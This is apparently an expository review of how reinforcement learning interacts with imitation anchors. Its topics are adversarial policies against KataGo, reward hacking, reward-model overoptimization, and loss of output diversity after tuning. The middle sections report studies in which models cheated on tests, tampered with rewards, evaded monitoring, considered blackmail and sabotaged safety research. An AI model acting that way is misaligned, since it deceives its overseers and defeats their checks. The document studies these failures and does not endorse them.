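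The intermediate stage in Ring-Zero served some of the same purpose as R1's demonstrations, but without human annotators. Tang and colleagues had found that scaling up RL alone produced reasoning that was hard to read and needlessly long. Selecting and shortening the model's own solutions gave it more concise reasoning to imitate.

These choices are easier when the check is reliable. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes what happens when a check accepts some wrong answers. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so it holds back rare correct answers as much as equally rare wrong answers that the check accepts.

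## When the reward can be exploited

RL trains an agent to increase its reward, so the results depend heavily on how closely the reward matches the goal. In Go, the reward is winning, which is also the goal. But an agent trained only to win can still have weaknesses that its training opponents never expose.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play without an imitation stage, much as AlphaZero did, so its failures are evidence about learning from wins and losses rather than about copying people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but could not see the network's weights.

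The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. This worked in 99.9% of games, and training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

Repeating the attack on the defended program revealed a more serious weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until just before the capture. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs.

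People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, studied the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional win almost every game. Other players have since beaten several more leading Go programs the same way.

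KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but it started winning again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defenses of their own. They trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in nine alternating rounds, and they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in case KataGo's network design caused the weakness.

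| Program under attack | Attack | Program's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick: KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
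| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games when its opponent used 4,096 simulations per move. Each defended program also beat the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary usually found another version of the ring attack, often with a small fraction of the computation that went into the defended program.

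The transformer's losses rule out the old network design as the cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining candidate. If ring positions arise in one self-play game in 100,000, learning to handle them would raise KataGo's self-play win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, so training would barely reward correcting the mistake. But KataGo would lose every game to an opponent who could always force a ring. AlphaStar's league included exploiters to find such weaknesses, and both KataGo studies suggest that training against a varied population may be more robust than plain self-play.

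KataGo's losses in these games were real, so they did not come from an error in the reward. The reward correctly scored every game KataGo played in training, but those games did not include the kind an attacker could use to beat it.

### Points instead of the race

Even in a game, the reward is sometimes only a stand-in for the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers used the points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

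The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and didn't finish the race, yet its score was on average about 20% higher than that of human players.

DeepMind (2020) classifies the points as a shaping reward, which an agent earns along the way to make learning easier. Such a reward can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. A potential-based reward gives the agent points for progress and takes away the same number for going back, so a full circle earns nothing. VPT instead prevented endless collecting by rewarding only a set quantity of each item.

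OpenAI suggested human demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish. The penalized objective shows roughly how much they could help. Suppose one player in 1,000 circles for points and the rest race, and treat the choice as a single action. If racing earns a reward of 1 and circling earns 1.2, the best policy races more often than it circles as long as λ is above 0.029. The penalty works in this example because people rarely circle and circling earns only slightly more reward than racing. Exploits of reward models and automatic checks don't always meet both conditions.

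### How far can a reward model be trusted?

Stiennon and colleagues had found that optimizing too hard against a reward model made summaries worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work instead, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized language models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

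They compared RL with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. Best-of-n needs no further training, and its distance from the original model has a known value:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the researchers found that these curves fit the gold score:

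best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d),

RL: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d).

The original model's score is zero. The constant α describes the early improvement, and β describes the damage that grows with distance. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The RL score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Meanwhile, the proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

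The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

At a given distance from the original model, training with a KL penalty produced a higher proxy score but no measurable improvement in the gold score. The penalty made training settle closer to the original model, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. AlphaStar's penalty had raised its test rating, but its reward was already correct, and the penalty only had to help the agent find ways to earn it. When a language model is trained against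 a faulty proxy, the difficulty is telling good answers from answers that merely score well, and distance from the original model helps little with that.

These curves date from 2022, and the gold model was an imperfect copy of human judgment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. It fitted the RL curve to their results, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The decline remained after correcting for answer length.

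Developers can also change how they use the proxy. In 2026, Wang and colleagues (not the KataGo team) described a method that gives a bonus to answers that the proxy scores highly but the model seldom writes. This hedges against the proxy being wrong about which answer is best. The method has no explicit KL penalty. They argue that staying near a reference model suppresses useful improvements and leaves the faulty objective in place. Their method's gold score peaked at 1.43, while GRPO reached 1.27 and PPO 1.20. A more pessimistic method, which assumed the worst plausible reward, got no higher than 0.79.

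Many developers now have a language model grade answers against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined training with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and checked its decisions with a panel of stronger models. As training went on, the share of newly met criteria that the grader had marked wrongly rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Medical runs with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy doesn't move the peak in true reward much.

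### Passing the tests without doing the task

Automated tests are less vague than a grader's preferences, but they check only what their author thought to test. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how readily models exploit such tests. Its tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass them only by cheating. Leading models often did, and stronger ones generally cheated more, though the rates depend heavily on the setup. *EvilGenie* (2025) cites one *ImpossibleBench* setting in which GPT-5 cheated around 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 around 5%. *EvilGenie* also found some cheating on problems that the models could have solved honestly.

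Those benchmarks test finished models, so they don't show what RL contributed, but training experiments do. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to write outputs that confused the language model checking part of its work, and adding a check on style stopped this. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models with deliberately flawed checks on a task where a program could score every answer exactly. In every repeated run, training with an overly generous check earned less true reward than training on the exact score.

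A flawed check does the most harm on problems that the model can't solve, because equally rewarded answers keep the relative odds they had under the anchor. Suppose that before optimization, a model solves a problem honestly in 20% of attempts and passes by an exploit in 1%. If the penalty for moving away from the anchor is very light, nearly all the model's answers will eventually pass, and about 5% of them will be exploits. If the model can't solve the problem at all, the exploit is the only way to pass, and its share rises from 1% to nearly 100%.

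*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that actual training can depart from this prediction. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, and developers often apply little or no KL penalty. What the model learns when a wrong answer passes on one problem can then affect its answers to others. The study therefore varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer, and found that this overlap can either suppress or amplify exploitation.

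*Checking the Checkers* (2026) brings together many such experiments. As the measured reward rose, the true reward stopped improving in some experiments and fell in others. In one set of mathematics runs, five of ten collapsed, and 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. Even with a fixed program checking logic puzzles, the measured and true rewards diverged after about 250 steps.

Imitation can teach a model the exploit. In one experiment that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, researchers first trained six models to imitate solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of RL, and their true reward collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true reward leveled off. Demonstrations therefore protect against an exploit only if they don't contain it, and a KL penalty toward a model that has learned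 the exploit gives little protection.

### When cheating spreads

Learning to exploit a reward may also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about ways to pass them anyway. The runs that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. They also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as ones where the model could use blackmail to avoid monitoring or frame a colleague. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such change.

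The result agrees with a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models trained on exploitable programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny also confirmed a remedy from that study. When they told the model during training that passing the tests was the only goal and that exploiting them was acceptable, it still cheated but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated. What a model learns about its own conduct seems to matter, as well as which actions earn a reward. However, another group found no measurable benefit from such prompts on the models it tested.

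Giving the model the same permission in advance did not work. The researchers trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented this kind of cheating as acceptable. Its answers to questions then endorsed this view, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran a much larger experiment. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to obtain an answer key, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. The model they started from never made unauthorized attacks.

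The model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader and no reward for misconduct. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. They chose the faulty environments deliberately, and they consider the result a plausible example of what happens when developers make no serious effort to prevent exploits during training. Because the model behaved well in ordinary tests, those tests would have missed the misconduct it engaged in for a score.

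### High rewards close to the anchor

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that even a strong KL penalty can fail to keep a model safe when the reward is wrong. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the paper, the reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. Whether the penalty works depends on how often the anchor's outputs have extremely large errors.

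A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose the anchor's outputs earn a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy produces outputs with rewards above 100 in 10% of cases and otherwise follows the anchor. The new policy's average reward is about 15 higher than the anchor's, and its KL divergence from the anchor is 1.06 nats. If it instead produces outputs with rewards above 10,000 in 0.1% of cases, the average is again about 15 higher, but the divergence is only 0.02 nats. Raising the threshold further and lowering the frequency in proportion keeps the gain at about 15 and brings the divergence as close to zero as one likes.

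If those extreme rewards come from errors, the model gets an excellent score but is no more useful than the anchor. The closed form for the best penalized policy also fails, because the rescaling constant Z is infinite at every λ. The trick stops working when the tail is lighter. If the chance of exceeding t were exp(−t), either version would raise the average reward by about 10, but the KL divergence from the anchor would be nearly 10 nats.

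The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. It also requires extremely large rewards. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly evidence of light tails. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

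Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit. Yet in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent in practice, because the features that inflate a reward model's score also make answers worse. They also conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

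A bounded reward removes the problem of extreme scores. If a check returns only 0 or 1, a policy within 0.02 nats of the anchor can't have an average reward more than 0.1 higher than the anchor's. Game results and most verifiable rewards are bounded, but that doesn't stop a model from using an exploit on a problem it can't solve. Limiting a reward can also distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a huge loss more than a moderate one.

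### Close to the imitator, far from the people

The anchor is only a model of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to this model doesn't guarantee that an agent stays close to the people it imitates. Suppose nobody would ever take a certain action, but the imitation policy gives it a probability of 1%. This mistake adds only 0.01 nats to KL(human ‖ imitator), the measure that imitation training minimizes. A new policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from human behavior is infinite.

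A good imitator can be expected to make such mistakes in new situations, because past behavior doesn't determine what people would do there. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. One explanation is that people will always act as they have, and another is that they will do so until some unprecedented event, then pursue maximum reward. Both fit the past equally well, so the second gets less weight only because its program is longer. Each extra bit adds at most 0.69 nats to the KL divergence from the imitator when an agent switches to that behavior. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, an agent can switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking with a total divergence of about 69 nats, however long it continues.

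More human data helps very little. It can make the simplest unprecedented event more complicated to describe, but that complexity grows extremely slowly.

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral generated the student's replies and also served as the anchor. A limit built into the policy, rather than a penalty, capped the divergence from the anchor at 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation.

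The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They could collect this reward reliably if both sides stayed silent. Most of their divergence from the base model came at the start, because once the conversation had fallen silent, the base model also gave more silence a high probability. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the base model's conversations beat those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

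An agent whose divergence from the base model is limited to 10 nats can do in every conversation something the base model would do in about one of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers responds to students with repeated silence. They recommend limiting the divergence over a whole conversation instead of per token, since a small allowance per token can add up to a permanent change in behavior.

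The theory's ideal imitator cannot be computed, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiment does not directly confirm the theorem. The agent earned reward by staying silent, which was a simple behavior rather than a clever plan saved for an unprecedented event. But the experiment does show that a fairly tight limit can allow behavior that people would hardly ever choose.

One proposed solution is a more cautious anchor. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of human behavior assigns to it, and the remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. If those explanations include the true one, the anchor is never more likely than a person to take a given action. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the anchor is then within that same KL divergence of human behavior. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language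 models. The method also needs a person to consult, as DAgger does, and it could keep an agent from finding good actions that no human would take.

### Which failures did games foretell?

CoastRunners was the clearest warning. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2016 that developers often have to use imperfect measures that are easy to compute, and that agents may exploit them. Language models have since exploited reward models, graders and test suites in this way. BRBot's overfitting to imitated Diplomacy players was a related case, although RLHF researchers had already seen the problem by then.

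The KataGo attack shows a weakness that would remain after someone fixed the reward. A language model trained with a flawless check could still fail on problems unlike any in its training, especially if someone searched for such problems. Wang, Gleave and colleagues published the attack in November 2022, a month after the overoptimization curves appeared, so it came too late to be a forecast.

Games with fixed rules could not show how a reward becomes less accurate as the policy changes, or how cheating spreads to other tasks. The boat agent could only steer a boat, but a language model that learns to cheat on programming tests can also write emails, use other software and operate computers.

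The game results also made the KL penalty look safer than it is. In AlphaStar and VPT, it only had to preserve useful behavior during training, and the worst a bad action could do was lose a game. Those successes did not test whether the penalty can keep an agent from harmful behavior that earns a higher reward.

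## Loss of human style and variety

An agent trained for reward can become less like a person in several ways. It may stop choosing the actions people would choose, respond the same way every time, or become hard for people to work with. These problems can occur separately, and fixing one may not help with another. Two of them occurred together in Diplomacy, where agents without a standing penalty got worse at predicting human moves and also did badly alongside human-like players.

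### One loss without another

Suppose people choose A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and two partners succeed if they make the same choice without consulting each other. The table compares four agents by how often each agent's most likely choice matches a person's, how often two of its attempts differ, and how often it succeeds with a human partner.

| Agent's choices | Resemblance | Variety | Success with a person |
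|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 30%, C 20% (exact copy) | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| Always A | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| A 20%, B 30%, C 50% | 20% | 62% | 29% |
| Always C | 20% | 0% | 20% |

An agent that always chooses A has no variety, but by this measure it resembles people as much as an exact copy does, and it is a better partner than the copy. The agent that reverses the human preferences keeps all the variety but resembles people less and is a worse partner.

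The KL penalty preserves human variety but shifts it toward actions with higher reward, and equally rewarded actions keep their original relative odds. Without the penalty, the best policy always chooses the action with the highest reward, even if its advantage is tiny.

Training without a penalty can also reduce variety among equally rewarded actions. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time, by another 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. In the simplest policy gradient, each answer has its own adjustable score, which changes on average by the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and the step size is one, the common method's score rises by 0.18 and the rarer one's by 0.06. The odds between them go from 3 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. A KL penalty would pull the odds back toward 3 to 1.

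### Human style in chess

Chess offers a direct test of whether playing strength and human style go together. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) measured how often chess programs predicted the moves of players on the website Lichess. It used nine groups of players, rated from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions per group. It tested Stockfish, a conventional engine, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. It also tested Maia, a set of nine networks that the researchers trained on 12 million games each to imitate players at one level.

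| Program | Rating of the players it predicted best | Accuracy on those players |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version tested | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on players rated 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Chess websites often create easier opponents by limiting how far an engine searches. This made Stockfish weaker but no more like a weak human, since even its shallow versions predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. One version of Leela predicted 40% of moves at every level. Each Maia network was trained to imitate players at one level and best predicted the moves of players near that level. The Maia networks agreed with one another in at least 65% of positions, more than any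 of them agreed with Stockfish or Leela, so human players of different strengths seem to share a recognizable style.

Adding a small tree search to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. piKL's search, which is anchored to a policy that imitates humans, improved the prediction of human chess moves, so Maia's loss probably comes from searching without an anchor rather than from search itself.

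### Working with people in Hanabi

The cooperative card game Hanabi is a more direct test of whether people would find an agent a good partner, which Maia's accuracy doesn't show. Players see one another's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints, so they rely on conventions about what a hint implies. A team earns one point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25, but loses all its points after three mistakes.

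Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, first trained a policy to imitate the human play in about 235,000 online games. They then used search to generate stronger games. A penalty for departing from the imitation policy, weighted by λ, kept these games similar to human play. Finally, they trained a network on the games with λ as an input, so its skill could be adjusted by changing λ. Playing with a copy of itself, the network averaged 21.8 points at λ = 10 and 22.7 at λ = 1, compared with 19.7 for the original imitation policy.

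The second stage used RL to train an agent to play with these simulated partners. The agent chose the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log p(a), where Q(a) is the expected score, p is the imitation policy and λ is 0.1. An action that people are ten times as likely to take as another therefore gains about 0.23 points over it. The λ log p(a) term mainly affects choices between actions with similar expected scores, favoring the one a human partner would expect. In the third stage, the agent searched during play to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations, with a heavier penalty for departing from the second-stage policy.

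The comparison agent learned by RL, without a penalty, to play with the original imitation policy, much like BRBot in Diplomacy. In the first experiment, 56 testers each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, without knowing which partner was which. In the second, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which agent was which.

| Human players | With an expert | With the comparison agent | With the penalized agent |
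|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 testers | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| Experts in repeated games | – | 21.2 | 22.2 |

The averages for all testers have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the first experiment doesn't show which of the two agents is better, and even their lead over the human experts is uncertain. In the repeated games, the penalized agent scored one point higher (p = 0.097) and achieved a perfect score in 32% of games, compared with 23% (p = 0.058). Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three stages separately, and the comparison agent also had no search during play, so the penalty may account for only part of an already small advantage.

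Practice with human-like partners seems to matter more. Earlier agents that learned without human data scored about 16 points with a similar imitation policy, while both agents here scored around 23 with simulated human partners. The second-stage policy always takes its top-ranked action, so it has no variety, though it can still be a good partner.

### What tuning does to a language model's variety

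In language models, researchers have mostly studied variety. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared a 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, of how often the summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. RLHF also made the model better at summarizing news articles, a task that was not part of its fine-tuning.

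Kirk and colleagues expected a heavier KL penalty to preserve variety, but it lowered both variety and performance. This pattern can't hold at every λ, because a heavy enough penalty would leave the model as it was after fine-tuning, when its summaries were more varied. Still, the result suggests that the formula for the optimum poorly predicts what happens in practical training at moderate values of λ.

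Later studies found that much of the loss happens before RL. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had successive versions of Tülu 3 70B write poems and scored how much the poems differed in meaning on a scale from 0 to 100. The score fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 10.8 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate chosen answers, therefore accounted for about 70% of the drop.

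Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, across 15 tasks. The table shows changes in the variety of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
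| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The RL stage had no KL penalty, yet on average it removed little variety. The fine-tuning data seem to have mattered more. Think learned from 2.3 million pieces of reasoning written by two other AI models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a wider range of sources, which typically restored about 40% of the lost variety. An imitation policy can be only as varied as its examples, whatever happens in RL. Think and Instruct also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

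RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because it changed less. It solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on one attempt, compared with 93% for Think. RL can narrow a model's answers considerably when the reward favors one approach. On the same problems, Instruct lost variety equal to 37% of the base model's during the RL stage.

Counting different words can miss such losses. On a creative-writing task, the wording of Think's stories became more varied (its score rose from 0.23 to 0.80), while their meaning became less varied (the score fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

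### A preference for the familiar

The people who compare answers may also favor sameness. *Verbalized Sampling* examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model considered it more probable. The study writes the reward as

r(a) = u(a) + α · log p(a),

where u(a) is the answer's real usefulness and α measures the preference for typical text. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. Putting this reward into the formula for the penalized optimum gives

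q(a) ∝ p(a)^γ · exp( u(a)/λ ), where γ = 1 + α/λ.

Raising the base model's probabilities to a power γ greater than 1 favors answers that were already common. Suppose a base model tells four equally good jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. At γ = 2, the most common joke's share rises to 53%. At γ = 6.7, which corresponds to α = 0.57 and λ = 0.1, it rises to 87%, and the rarest joke almost disappears. These numbers are only illustrative, because the study estimated α from probabilities averaged per token, not from the probabilities of whole answers.

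This account is compatible with that of GX-Chen and colleagues, who traced lost variety to the penalized objective. Raters who prefer familiar text rarely give two answers equal rewards, and a small λ magnifies their preference. A better optimizer wouldn't help, because it would follow the biased reward more closely. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), such effects persist as preference data grows.

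The estimate of α may be too high, however. The study matched answers on correctness but not on clarity or organization, so raters may have preferred some typical answers for good reasons.

### Reasoning that converges on familiar problems

Models trained with an automatic check can still converge on a few ways of reasoning, even though the check does not score familiar text higher. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without a KL penalty. During training, its solutions to a given problem became more alike in wording, logic and meaning.

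The researchers then counted three-word fragments of mathematical reasoning that recurred across solutions to the same problem. After 50 training steps, they found 856 on problems used in training and 840 on other problems. After 200 steps, the counts were 4,673 and 3,476. When they grouped solutions by structure, the solutions fell into at most two groups for 45% of the training problems, compared with 22% of the other problems. These percentages are rough because each set had only about 50 problems.

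The difference was large enough to help identify training problems. The researchers drew 32 solutions to each problem and measured how similar the closest ones were. Across eight models, this measure ranked a training problem above an unfamiliar one 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked almost as well after they reworded the problems.

This result fits the policy-gradient example, in which the more common of two correct methods gets more reinforcement. It also shows why average variety can be misleading, because a model can keep much of its variety on new problems while repeating itself on the ones it was trained on.

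### Do users want variety?

Varied wrong answers don't help someone who asks for a train time or a working program. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of Think's loss of variety remained when they counted only correct answers. Less than 10% remained on one programming test, 57% to 64% on school mathematics problems, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Much of the apparent loss can therefore come from removing errors, but the proportion depends on the task.

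*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* proposes counting variety only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of its results, models tuned on preferences retain more variety by this measure. Contractors also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, which shows that tuning can make a model easier to work with.

For creative work, the objection is weaker. In the Olmo tests, the measured number of different stories a model wrote in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 after tuning. A language model judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but it may have shared their bias toward polished, typical prose. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model was given the opening "Without a goodbye" three times, and each time it wrote about a woman named Elara who had vanished,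 leaving her side of the bed cold.

A user who reads only one of these stories may be satisfied, but the sameness becomes a problem when many people consult the same few models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites work by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. Researchers can't detect this loss of variety by asking users to rate single answers.

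The same concern applies to opinions. On prompts about contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. In *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) simulated populations with language models to see whether the models could replace human research subjects, and found that tuning reduced the diversity of the simulated populations' concepts. A lack of variety can also frustrate individual users. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on gwern.net, describes models that would not write unrhymed poetry.

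### Do remedies from games carry over?

A penalty for departing from a fixed model of human play helped Diplodocus keep human conventions, and most RLHF already uses a similar penalty. It has done less to preserve variety in language models, partly because the reference model is usually a fine-tuned one that has already lost much of its variety. Diplodocus's reference model had learned from many players with different habits, whereas Olmo's Think version learned from two AI teachers. A penalty for departing from the fine-tuned Think model could preserve at most the 38% of variety that remained after fine-tuning.

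Improving the imitation data is therefore at least as promising. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias toward sameness. Some models started with more variety than the target data and others with less, and further fine-tuning brought both groups closer to the data's level of variety.

Game developers also used conditioning, as when AlphaStar received a human build order to follow. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces Maia's nine networks with one model, trained on 169 million games, that predicts the moves of players at different skill levels. The simplest counterpart in a language model is a more specific prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* prompts a model for several answers and their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompts. With Tülu after DPO, it recovered 67% of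 the base model's variety, compared with 24% for an ordinary prompt.

Most of this benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompts scored 1.83, a request for a list 2.93, and a request for a list with probabilities 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better than asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of them in up to 100 attempts when asked for a list, and 78% with the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt. A model that repeats itself under ordinary prompts can still have other answers available.

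The technique also made models better at imitating people. When GPT-4.1 played someone being asked for a charitable donation, its donations were as realistic as those of a small model fine-tuned on real conversations, but its language was still more complex than people's.

Prompting is only a partial counterpart to AlphaStar's build orders, which kept the agent practicing varied strategies during training. A prompt given after training can recover only what the model still has. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) is closer to AlphaStar's approach because it uses conditioning during RL, training a model to produce different kinds of output on request. Any such method works only if the model keeps responding to the condition, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) finds a loss of this ability on prompts that ask models to adopt different perspectives.

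## Imitation policies as guides for search and sampling

An imitation policy can choose actions directly or guide a search. In AlphaGo, the network that copied human moves was better than the RL policy at selecting moves for the search to examine, even though the RL policy was the stronger player on its own. Similarly, a language model that seldom answers a problem correctly on its first attempt may still produce a correct answer in hundreds of attempts.

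### Three simulations of a search

AlphaGo's successors choose which move to explore next much as AlphaGo did, by taking the one with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

This is the move's average evaluation plus the bonus for moves that the policy network (the prior) gives a high probability. Here n(a) is the number of times the move has been tried, and N is the total number of tries for all moves.

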